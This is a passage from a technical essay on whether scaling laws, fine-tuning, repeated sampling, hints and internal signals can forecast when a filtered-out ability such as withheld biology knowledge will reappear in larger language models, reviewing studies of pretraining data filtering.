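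How many steps the model must get right also depends on the user. An expert who can correct most of the mistakes may need the model for only one or two steps, so the smoother score better reflects the real risk. Someone who can recognize a correct answer can keep asking until the model gives one. If a model is right 1.8% of the time and its attempts are independent, 100 attempts give an 84% chance of at least one correct answer. Repetition helps less if the model keeps making the same mistake. For users who can check answers, the failure level should be far below 50%, in the range where a small test is most likely to produce a score of zero.

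## How well do scaling laws predict a particular ability?

Developers can often forecast a large model's loss quite accurately from much smaller models. But a filter fails when a model reaches a certain score on the withheld ability, so forecasters also have to predict that score. They usually predict the loss from the model's size and training data, then predict the score from the loss. Each step adds error, and a forecast of one ability can be badly wrong even when the loss forecast is good.

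### The standard formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the most widely used scaling law:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is from having too little data. The constants $A$ and $B$ set the size of these terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

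To find the five constants, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. For each model, let $z$ be the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual loss. The fit minimizes the total of a penalty called the Huber loss,

$$H(z) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 & \text{if } |z| \leq \delta \\ \delta\left(|z| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\right) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \delta = 0.001.$$

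Once the prediction error exceeds about 0.1%, the penalty grows only in proportion to the error, so a few unusual training runs do not dominate the fit. No direct calculation gives the best constants, so a program starts from many initial guesses, improves each one step by step and keeps the best result.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the points in a published graph and repeated the fit. They found that the original program had stopped too early. The original and refitted formulas are

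$$L = 1.6934 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.3392}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.2849}} \quad\text{and}\quad L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}.$$

The constants look very different, but for small models the two formulas give almost the same loss. The table uses 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the best ratio under the refitted formula.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Loss, original | Loss, refitted |
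|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ | 1.79 | 1.88 |

The gap of 0.05 nats in the second row corresponds to a large difference in compute, because loss falls slowly at this size. Under the refitted formula, a model would need about ten times as much compute to get from a loss of 1.97 to 1.92. A 3% error in the loss could therefore put a forecast of when a model will reach a certain loss off by a factor of ten in compute.

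### Fits that agree on small models and disagree on large ones

Fixing the program does not fully solve this problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other constants that fit each of four published series of models at least as well as those the standard procedure found. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

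Part of this range comes from poor fitting, since the standard procedure's total penalty was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But on artificial data, two fits that were both within 1% of the lowest penalty differed by a factor of 75. These are the extremes, so a typical error should be smaller. Even so, a laboratory should report the whole range of good fits, because a single curve doesn't show it.

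*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) measured the error on real models, including runs that used up to 1,024 times as much compute as those in the fit. The standard formula's average penalty was 11 to 12 times higher on these runs than on the fitted ones. By the definition of $H$, the typical miss therefore rose from just under 1% of the loss to between 9% and 10%. The paper promotes a rival method, but it used the fitting procedure that worked best for the standard formula.

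### From loss to a test score

The usual link between loss and a test score $y$ is an S-shaped curve,

$$y = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}},$$

where $b$ is the score from guessing, $a$ is how far the score can rise above that, $L_0$ is the loss at the halfway point and $k$ is the steepness. At the halfway point, an error of $\Delta L$ in the loss changes the predicted score by about $\frac{ka}{4}\,\Delta L$. Far from that point, the same error hardly matters.

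Suppose a four-option test has $b = 0.25$, $a = 0.7$, $k = 10$ and $L_0 = 1.95$. The two formulas predict losses of 1.97 and 1.92 for the 70-billion-parameter model, which correspond to scores of 57% and 65%. The same 0.05 difference in loss, between 2.45 and 2.40, would change the score by only 0.3 points. Doubling the steepness $k$ would roughly double the eight-point gap.

Small models on the flat part of the curve provide almost no information about $k$ or $L_0$, because noise in their scores hides small improvements. On a test with 1,000 questions, the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of about 1.4 points, much larger than a true improvement of 0.3 points. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. It fitted an S-shaped curve, with model size in place of loss, to the near-zero competition mathematics scores of the two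 smallest Qwen2.5 models. The curve predicted a score of almost 100% for the version with 32 billion parameters, which scored 12%.

A steep relationship between loss and score is less of a problem for predicting when a model will cross a fixed score, because a steeper curve narrows the range of losses in which the crossing can happen. Forecasters still have to know where that range lies and how much compute it takes to reach it.

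Filtering makes the link between loss and ability less reliable. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), models with the same loss have the same abilities only if they were trained on the same data. Filtering changes the data, so a laboratory cannot safely fit the link on unfiltered models and apply it to filtered ones. A filtered model and an unfiltered one could have the same average loss but very different knowledge of biology.

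Multiple-choice scoring adds another source of error because probability can move among the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that models that gave the right answer the same probability could differ by many orders of magnitude in the probability they gave to wrong ones. They measured correlations with training compute and did not test forecasts, so their results explain why errors arise but not how large they would be.

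### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known successful forecasts come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a simpler law, $L(C) = aC^b + c$, to models trained with at most about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this law to predict very accurately the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data.

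OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It skipped the loss and fitted the average logarithm of the pass rate $p$ directly:

$$-\overline{\ln p}\,(C) = g\,C^{-h},$$

where $g$ and $h$ are positive constants. It registered these predictions before training ended.

OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 left out the 15 hardest problems. OpenAI explains that very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate, so it used only problems that every small model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It sorted these problems into six groups by difficulty and published a graph for the third easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored below the forecast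 on the easiest problems. A safety forecaster would care most about abilities that small models almost never show, like the ability to solve the 15 omitted problems.

OpenAI also reported a reversed trend on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, but GPT-4 did very well. Extrapolating from the earlier scores would have predicted a further decline.

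### How many abilities follow a clean trend?

OpenAI chose which forecasts to publish, so its report does not show how often such forecasts succeed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough to closely fit a simple formula relating score to loss. On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much, showed no trend, or fell as models improved.

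The share of abilities that are unpredictable may be lower than 61%. An S-shaped curve might fit some of the tasks with sudden jumps, although fitting a jump after it happens is much easier than predicting it. Some of the irregular results also depended on how the experiment was set up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models tested covered too narrow a range of losses.

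The text used to measure loss matters too. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one training set looked better than another when researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Background loss therefore needs to be measured on a fixed, carefully chosen set of text, or a forecaster could mistake a change in the measure for an effect of the filter.

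### Can small experiments be trusted?

*Small-Scale Experiments* reports more encouraging results for predicting loss. The researchers fitted the standard formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. They found that earlier small-scale studies had often failed because of poor hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training. When the researchers tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

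Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. The share of settings that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. The search is still practical, because training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 1,024 models with 34 million.

The successful forecast covered an eightfold increase in parameters, or about 64 times the compute if the data grows in proportion. Larger extrapolations depend mostly on the loss that no amount of scaling can remove. Lourie and colleagues estimated this constant repeatedly, each time from a different sample of 128 runs per size, and the estimates varied widely. Careful tuning can therefore make small models useful for forecasting without making a forecast over several orders of magnitude reliable.

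### Replacing the fixed formulas

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) also tried to improve predictions of ability from loss in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. They trained a neural network called NeuNeu on the records of 144 earlier training runs. NeuNeu uses a model's test scores from the first 20% of a run, and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, to predict the scores for the rest of the run.

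Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, forecast a model's performance from statistics of its token predictions as it processes an expert's solution. They tested this within a single run of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For comparison, van Adrichem and colleagues tested how well a standard S-shaped curve predicted a larger model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

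| Forecast | Tests | Increase in compute | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped link from loss (Hu and colleagues) | 66 | Up to 5 times | 3.6 |
| NeuNeu (Hu and colleagues) | 66 | Up to 5 times | 2.0 |
| Curve from loss (Patel and colleagues) | 10 | 18 times | 5.9 |
| Curve from training steps (Patel and colleagues) | 10 | 18 times | 5.5 |
| Token statistics (Patel and colleagues) | 10 | 18 times | 2.4 |
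| Curve from compute (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 1 | 10 times | 12 |
| Curve from compute (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 1 | 1,000 times | 13 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty and only the last two rows show forecasts for a larger model based on smaller ones. The true score in those two rows was 25.9%, and both forecasts were only about half that.

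The error of 3.6 points in the first row comes entirely from the link between loss and score, because Hu and colleagues gave that method the true future loss. A real forecast would also include error from predicting the loss. The link's error was about four times as large on unfamiliar kinds of model as on new runs of familiar ones.

NeuNeu did better mainly because it used scores from earlier in the run. About 90% of its improvement remained when the researchers removed all information about token probabilities. Relying on earlier scores is a drawback for forecasting filter failure, because a model that scores at chance for the first fifth of training has a flat score history. NeuNeu's uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate, with 77.6% of the true scores falling within its 80% ranges.

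The errors that Patel and colleagues averaged also vary a lot between tests. Their method had the lowest error on only five of the ten tests. On one set of easy science questions it missed by 4.9 points, while the curve based on loss missed by 0.1. They have not shown that their method can forecast from one model size to another.

### What a curve for implicit inference would need

All of these methods need a signal from the small models, meaning a measurement that changes with scale and is related to the ability. The signal can be a score above chance, an occasional correct answer or a change in token probabilities. Without one, many curves fit the small models' results equally well but predict different results for larger models. Standard scaling laws do not provide a signal when models score at chance, but researchers have other ways to get one.

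To fit a scaling curve for implicit inference, researchers would need to train models of several sizes from scratch, using the same recipe and mix of data. Clues to a hidden fact would make up a fixed proportion of the data, and the researchers would train a matching series without the clues for comparison. Each size would need well-tuned settings and several random seeds. The score would have to compare the right answer with plausible wrong ones, and the researchers would have to leave at least one larger model out of the fit to test the forecast.

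The two-step method has nine constants, five in the formula for loss and four in the link to the score. A handful of models is too few to estimate them all, especially if most score near chance. Repeating the experiment with more and fewer clues would help show whether a model failed to make the inference because it was too small or because it had too little evidence.

The main studies of implicit inference do not include a curve for forecasting the ability in larger models, though less prominent work might. Treutlein and colleagues mostly compared only two models. Berglund and colleagues tested six but did not use the results to forecast how a larger one would perform. The forecasting studies above tested models on exams, mathematics and coding, with no hidden facts to infer. Marosi and Antal's experiments on withheld skills come closer to testing this kind of inference.

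For latent multi-hop reasoning, even the smallest models useful for forecasting may take a lot of compute to train. In *Physics of Language Models*, 8-billion-parameter models needed a trillion training tokens, or about $5 \times 10^{22}$ operations, half as many as the largest model in van Adrichem and colleagues' GSM8K forecasts. If smaller models show no other sign of progress, a laboratory would need several training runs of that size before it had a trend to extrapolate.

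## Can an ability be predicted before any model shows it?

When every small model scores at chance and there is no other signal, a forecaster has to rely on judgement, as Leo Gao did in the failed prediction about combining facts. Researchers have looked for a signal by fine-tuning small models, sampling their answers thousands of times, using their scores on other tests, giving them hints and examining their internal workings. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that researchers could not yet tell whether new methods would make emergent abilities easier to forecast. Since then, researchers have made an accurate forecast by giving hints to models with a thousandth of the target model's compute. Implicit inference is harder to forecast, because help that makes the test easier can also give away what the model is supposed to infer.

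### Fine-tuning small models on the task

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data makes it appear in weaker models still. They described the score $y$ as a flat line that bends upwards once pre-training loss $L$ falls below a point $E$:

$$y = B + A\max(E - L,\ 0).$$

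$B$ is the score from guessing and $A$ is the steepness after the bend. They fine-tuned many saved versions of a small model on different amounts of task data, then fitted how $E$ depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$:

$$E(D) = E_0 + k(\ln D)^{\alpha}.$$

Finally, they set $D$ to the few worked examples already in the prompt. This gives the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

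Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. The version with 3 billion parameters stayed near chance on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA (a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical), while larger versions improved. Forecasts from the 3-billion-parameter model were within 0.1 nats of the true value of $E$ on all four. The researchers then left out that model's later saved versions to see how early a forecast could succeed. Successful forecasts were possible up to 4.3 times the compute in advance on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. Forecasts from weaker models missed by more than 0.1 nats, some by a wide margin.

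They also made a forecast for APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which even the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.16%. They predicted the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 nats lower, or at about 325 billion parameters. Nobody can check this because Meta released no LLaMA 2 model that large.

A margin of 0.1 nats is wide compared with a lead of two to four times in compute. It corresponds to roughly three times as much compute by the conversion in the APPS forecast, and to about eight times as much by the previous section's refitted scaling law for a model trained with $10^{22}$ operations. A forecast could therefore miss by more than its lead and still count as a success, though many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1 nats.

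In an experiment especially relevant to filtering, Snell and colleagues studied two OpenLLaMA series that differ only in their training text. They therefore compared the series by their loss on a separate set of web text, much as Marosi and Antal use background loss. The method correctly predicted which series would improve first on MMLU.

### Sampling a model many times

A model that scores zero on a short test may still answer correctly once in 10,000 attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured such rates in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* with a procedure called PassUntil. The model keeps answering a question until it has been right $r$ times, usually once or twice. If this takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. They capped the attempts at 100,000 on most tasks.

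They trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and fitted the success rate $p$ to model size $N$ with

$$p = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}},$$

which has the same form as the formula for answers that need several correct tokens. From the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted the largest model's success rate on the programming test HumanEval almost exactly (5.99%). On a task of naming films from strings of emojis, they predicted 0.31% and the true rate was 0.26%. However, the largest model used only about 2.5 times as much compute as the next largest, so these were short extrapolations.

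In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested longer extrapolations on GSM8K with Pythia, a family of open models. They predicted $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Forecasts were reliable only from models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute for $k = 1$ or 100, and within a factor of about 30 for $k = 10{,}000$. For $k = 1$ and 100, the error in $-\ln p$ levelled off at about 10%. If the true rate were 1%, an error of that size would give a forecast of about 0.6% or 1.6%.

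Some abilities improve faster than the formula predicts. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in its prompt. On five of them, the success rate accelerated as models grew, so a forecast from the smallest models would have put the ability's arrival too late. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that the acceleration comes from a second circuit that improves faster and eventually takes over, as in grokking, but they call their test of this idea superficial. They also prove that chaining several steps that each follow the formula would slow growth instead, because the hardest step eventually limits success on the whole task.

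Guessing can also look like ability at these low rates. Hu and colleagues removed nine of 50 film questions because the answers were titles such as "It", common words that models of every size produced by accident at about the same rate.

### A success rate of one in 10,000

Suppose a model trained with compute $C_0$ succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and the success rate grows tenfold with each tenfold increase in compute. The chance of seeing at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$, so a 95% chance requires

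$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Compute | Success rate | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1\,C_0$ | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| $C_0$ | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| $10\,C_0$ | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| $100\,C_0$ | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| $1{,}000\,C_0$ | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| $5{,}000\,C_0$ | 1 in 2 | 5 |

A laboratory that makes 300 attempts per model would probably first notice the ability at $100\,C_0$. With 30,000 attempts, it would notice the ability at $C_0$, which is 1/100 of that compute and 1/5,000 of the compute at which a model succeeds half the time.

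But a single success does not show how fast the rate is growing, so the laboratory needs results from at least one more model. Collecting 100 successes from each of the models at $0.1\,C_0$ and $C_0$ would take about 11 million attempts in total. Even then, random error alone would leave a 95% range of roughly $1{,}500\,C_0$ to $16{,}000\,C_0$ for the point where a model succeeds half the time. With ten successes from each, the estimate could be off by a factor of 40 in either direction.

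The assumption of steady tenfold growth matters even more. Suppose the rate $p$ rises from 1 in 10,000 at $C_0$ to 1 in 1,000 at $10\,C_0$, but growth follows the formula used by Hu and colleagues, with compute in place of model size. The first tenfold increase in compute lowers $-\ln p$ by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, and each further tenfold increase lowers it by a quarter of its current value. The rate then reaches 50% at about a billion times $C_0$, compared with 5,000 times under steady tenfold growth. Both curves fit the first two models exactly. At $100\,C_0$, steady growth predicts 1% and the formula predicts 0.56%. The laboratory could usually tell these rates apart with about 3,000 attempts, but only after training a model that large.

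Sampling can also forecast how an existing model will behave over many more queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this for behaviours that never appear during testing, but it does not predict how more training would change the model.

### Using scores on other tests

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided training models altogether. They collected the scores of 77 public models on standard tests and found that three combinations of those scores accounted for about 97% of the variation. The three roughly represent general ability, reasoning and programming. Writing them as a vector $S$, they fitted accuracy $a$ on a new task with

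$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a} = \beta \cdot S + \alpha.$$

Their main fit used 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, about $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations. It accurately predicted the scores of larger models on tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. For arithmetic they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that, because many models under the original limit already had close to perfect scores. They found that the formulas they published in May 2024 were also accurate for models released later, including one with 405 billion parameters.

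The method needs a few models that score above chance, even if only slightly. Using many model families makes finding such models more likely, but it does not help if every model is at chance. The forecast also needs the larger model's scores on the standard tests. Before that model exists, a laboratory would have to predict those scores too, so the method alone cannot forecast the ability of a model that has not been trained.

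Forecasts based on compute can also become outdated as training methods improve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 models to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of compute. Estimates from earlier models held up well for later ones on four of six tests. In mathematics, however, the attainable score kept rising, so an old forecast would have overestimated the compute needed to reach a given score.

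### Giving small models hints

The longest accurate forecast comes from *Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026), in which van Adrichem and colleagues make a test gradually easier by giving models hints. At hint level $H = 0$ a model takes the ordinary test, and at higher levels it gets more help. One kind of hint shows the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. Both leave out the final answer so that the model cannot copy it. A third kind, logit mixing, uses a stronger model as a teacher. Both models give every possible next token a raw score, and the method adds $H$ times the teacher's scores to those of the model under test before choosing a token.

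Scores rose smoothly as the hints became stronger, and a stronger hint had much the same effect as a larger model. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore fitted a single formula to compute $C$ and hint level together:

$$a = \max\left(F,\ B + \frac{A-B}{1+e^{-(\beta_1\log_{10}C+\beta_2H+\beta_3)}}\right).$$

$F$ is a floor for the weakest models, and $B$ and $A$ are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve. A small model's scores with hints help estimate $\beta_1$, the effect of compute, even if the model scores zero without hints. Setting $H = 0$ then gives a forecast for the ordinary test.

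They tested this on Delphi, a series of models trained with $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ operations. Without hints, every model below $10^{22}$ operations scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K. The teacher for logit mixing was Llama 3.1 8B, with the worked solution in its prompt. Using only models with up to $10^{20}$ operations, they predicted the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points, while the ordinary curve was off by 13. They repeated the forecast with nine cut-offs, and the average error was 3.3 points. The largest error was 6.6 points, when the fit used only models with at most 0.03% of the target's compute.

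This accuracy depended on training most model sizes three times with different random seeds. With one run per size, the average error rose to 10.2 points. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results from the whole series, so this was not a blind forecast. The series also has only one model at the largest size.

Showing worked solutions was less effective on Delphi, because models below $10^{22}$ operations scored at most 12% even after seeing a whole solution without its answer. Forecasts from partial solutions were too high and those from hidden words were too low, so the researchers averaged the two. Across Delphi and four other model families, the average beat the ordinary curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. When forecasting from the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, where the ordinary curve had failed badly, the average missed the largest model's score by only 3 points. But the other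 four families were not designed for studying scale, so their models may differ in more than size.

Some kinds of help carry no information about the future. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues simply gave the correct answer with probability $H$, so that a model's accuracy became

$$a(H) = H + (1-H)\,a(0).$$

Any two models that score zero without hints then have identical scores at every hint level, even if one is close to acquiring the ability. The researchers prove that the same problem affects any hint whose effect depends only on the score without hints, so a useful hint has to leave part of the task for the model to do.

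*Before They Can Solve* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents, models that use software tools to complete programming tasks. Repeated sampling works badly for models not yet trained as agents because many of them can't reliably write a valid tool command. The paper instead tests these models on records of successful attempts by trained agents. Across ten models, the resulting rankings closely matched their scores after further training. But ranking existing models does not show how large a model must be to succeed.

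### Warning signs inside a network

Measures of progress inside a model can also give warning, but so far only when researchers know which circuit to look for. Howe (*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, 2026) trained small networks on an artificial language and predicted when each would learn induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it before. A component that attends to the previous token forms first. Across 30 training runs, the timing of its appearance almost perfectly predicted the order in which the networks learned induction.

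Across 80 runs, the warning typically came only after 84% of the training needed. It could also be false. In a second language, where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, the component appeared in all ten networks that Howe had prevented from learning induction. Requiring an early change in behaviour as well removed these false alarms. The method predicts when an ability will appear within one training run, but not the model size at which it will appear.

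### Which methods suit implicit inference?

Fine-tuning can teach a model the answer it was supposed to infer. If experimenters fine-tune a model on the statement that City 50337 is Paris, the model no longer has to infer this from the city's distances to other cities. Similarly, if biology was filtered out of a model's training data, fine-tuning the model on biology restores some of what the filter removed.

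I suggest fine-tuning on other hidden facts and keeping the one of interest for the final test, though these studies did not test this approach. Even then, fine-tuning could teach the model to infer hidden facts in general instead of revealing how well it already could. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), fine-tuning on some subjects taught a small model to infer from examples in its prompt which kind of fact to supply, and it could then do so for other subjects. Snell and colleagues extrapolate to almost no fine-tuning, which should reduce this problem, but they do not know why fine-tuning makes abilities appear earlier.

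Repeated sampling works only if the forecaster can distinguish inference from guessing. A model might name Paris more than once in 10,000 attempts just because Paris is a famous city, so the forecaster again needs a matching model trained without the clues. If the model trained with the clues succeeds twice in every 10,000 attempts and the other succeeds once, the forecaster needs about 235,000 attempts from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a one-word answer, the forecaster can read the model's probability of giving that answer directly instead of sampling, but still needs the comparison and must forbid written reasoning, which Hu and colleagues allowed in their film task.

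Like average loss, scores on other tests are poor predictors of the withheld ability because filtering weakens their link with it. A formula fitted to unfiltered public models would probably overestimate how well a filtered model answers questions about viruses.

Most hints have a problem similar to that of fine-tuning. A worked solution puts the reasoning in the prompt, so the model no longer has to do it internally. If the prompt names Stevie Wonder as the singer of "Superstition", a question about the singer's mother requires only ordinary recall.

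A laboratory could adapt the method by treating the number of clues in the training data as the hint level, though this is again my own inference and untested. It would train small models on data with many clues, fit accuracy as a function of both compute and the number of clues, and extrapolate to the number left after filtering. GPT-4 inferred more than GPT-3.5 from the same clues, so this approach, unlike giving away answers, could distinguish between models that all score zero on the real data. But every hint level would need its own training runs. The extrapolation could also fail if sparse clues change how a model learns, as changes in the mix of data did in the grokking experiments.

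Predicting an ability from a model's internals requires knowing which circuit produces it, and the studies of inductive inference have not identified one that forms during pre-training. Even in fine-tuned models, repeated runs produced different steering vectors for the same hidden fact. Chaining is better understood, but its most obvious precursor, recall of the linking fact, would have been a misleading predictor. In the LLaMA-2 models that Yang and colleagues examined, recall of that fact improved with size but use of it did not.

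## Does removing training data work better or worse as models grow?

Researchers have compared filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes, and the filtered models usually fall further behind on the withheld subject as both grow. Anthropic and Moonshot, which build much larger models, have reported weaker effects from filtering. Part of this disagreement is about how to measure the effect, because a filtered model can keep improving on the subject while falling further behind an unfiltered one.

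### How a slowdown of 7,000 is calculated

Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on educational web pages. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as biology. At each size they trained an unfiltered model, a document-filtered model and two token-filtered models. For the token-filtered models, they either replaced medical tokens with placeholders or excluded them from the loss.

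They then calculated how much compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical articles equally badly. Let $L_f$ be the medical loss of a filtered model trained with compute $C_f$. Rathi and Radford plotted the unfiltered models' losses against compute on logarithmic axes, joined the points with straight lines, and read off the compute $C_b$ at which an unfiltered model has the same loss $L_f$. The compute slowdown is

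$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}.$$

For the largest models, $S$ was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with the placeholder. Both kinds of filtering slowed larger models more than smaller ones.

These slowdowns can be converted to model sizes because each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 corresponds to an unfiltered model about $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$ times smaller, which means the document-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. No model in the series was that small, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extrapolating the line below the smallest model.

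Loss also overstates how well token filtering works, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge, because the method directly stops a model from learning to predict the tokens it is later tested on. A model might know something about a disease and still give its name a very low probability. Rathi and Radford therefore also gave their largest models medical exams. The filtered models scored around chance on two of the exams and did not do noticeably worse on subjects far from medicine.

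They also asked the models common health questions and had another AI model grade the answers. Token filtering lowered correctness scores by a factor of 10 to 20. When asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model mentioned contaminated food but named the wrong bacteria, while one of the token-filtered models gave bullying and social media as causes. These tests confirm that the filter worked at 1.8 billion parameters. But the smaller models weren't capable enough to be tested this way, so the only evidence that filtering becomes more effective with size comes from measurements of loss.

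### How much a filter lowers a test score

O'Brien and colleagues trained larger models, but only at one size, 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set and 9.4% of those in a smaller set used at the end of training. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about the withheld biology, with little or no loss in other areas. They did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant scientific abstract, so the filter had removed the facts but left most of the ability to use them.

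This is strong evidence that filtering can work at that size, but the unfiltered model did not perform at expert level either. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it got about half the questions right on the public version of the test. The result does not show how the same filter would affect a model that would otherwise perform well on the subject.

One of their failed experiments also suggests that a filtered model can score higher on a multiple-choice test without learning any more correct facts. They had an AI model rewrite papers on the withheld subject to contain false information, then added these to the last stage of training. They hoped this would teach the filtered models wrong answers, but it often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to exploit clues in the questions.

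At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, measured a smaller effect. They trained pairs of filtered and unfiltered models on the same number of documents, and they describe the model size only as "medium". The filter targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a four-option test of such knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they call a 33% reduction. This is a percentage of the score above the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

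$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%.$$

Subtracting the guessing score makes sense, but dividing by a number as small as 8.7 magnifies any error. Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points on each score. If those margins are independent standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be between 22% and 44%.

The unfiltered model also had little knowledge to lose. If filtering cut the above-chance part of an 80% score by a third, the model would still score about 62%. A 33% reduction could therefore leave a model knowing almost nothing or a great deal.

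Chen and colleagues also found that an accurate classifier does not guarantee an effective filter. They tested their classifiers on harmful and harmless documents written by AI models. When they used the most accurate one as a second check after a classifier that took less compute to run, the filtered models did slightly better on the weapons test than the unfiltered ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ from the AI-written ones. Developers therefore have to train models on the filtered data to find out how well a filter works.

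### Two more studies across model sizes

Proteins allow a cleaner test than web pages because databases record which organism each protein comes from, so filtering them requires no guesswork. A protein language model treats a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns to fill in hidden letters. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without proteins from viruses. They trained every model on the same number of tokens, so the models differed only in size and filtering.

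One test measured how well each model predicted the effects of mutations, using the correlation between the model's ranking of mutations and laboratory measurements (1 is a perfect match). The table shows how much this correlation rose from the smallest model to the largest.

| Proteins tested | Gain without filtering | Gain with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |

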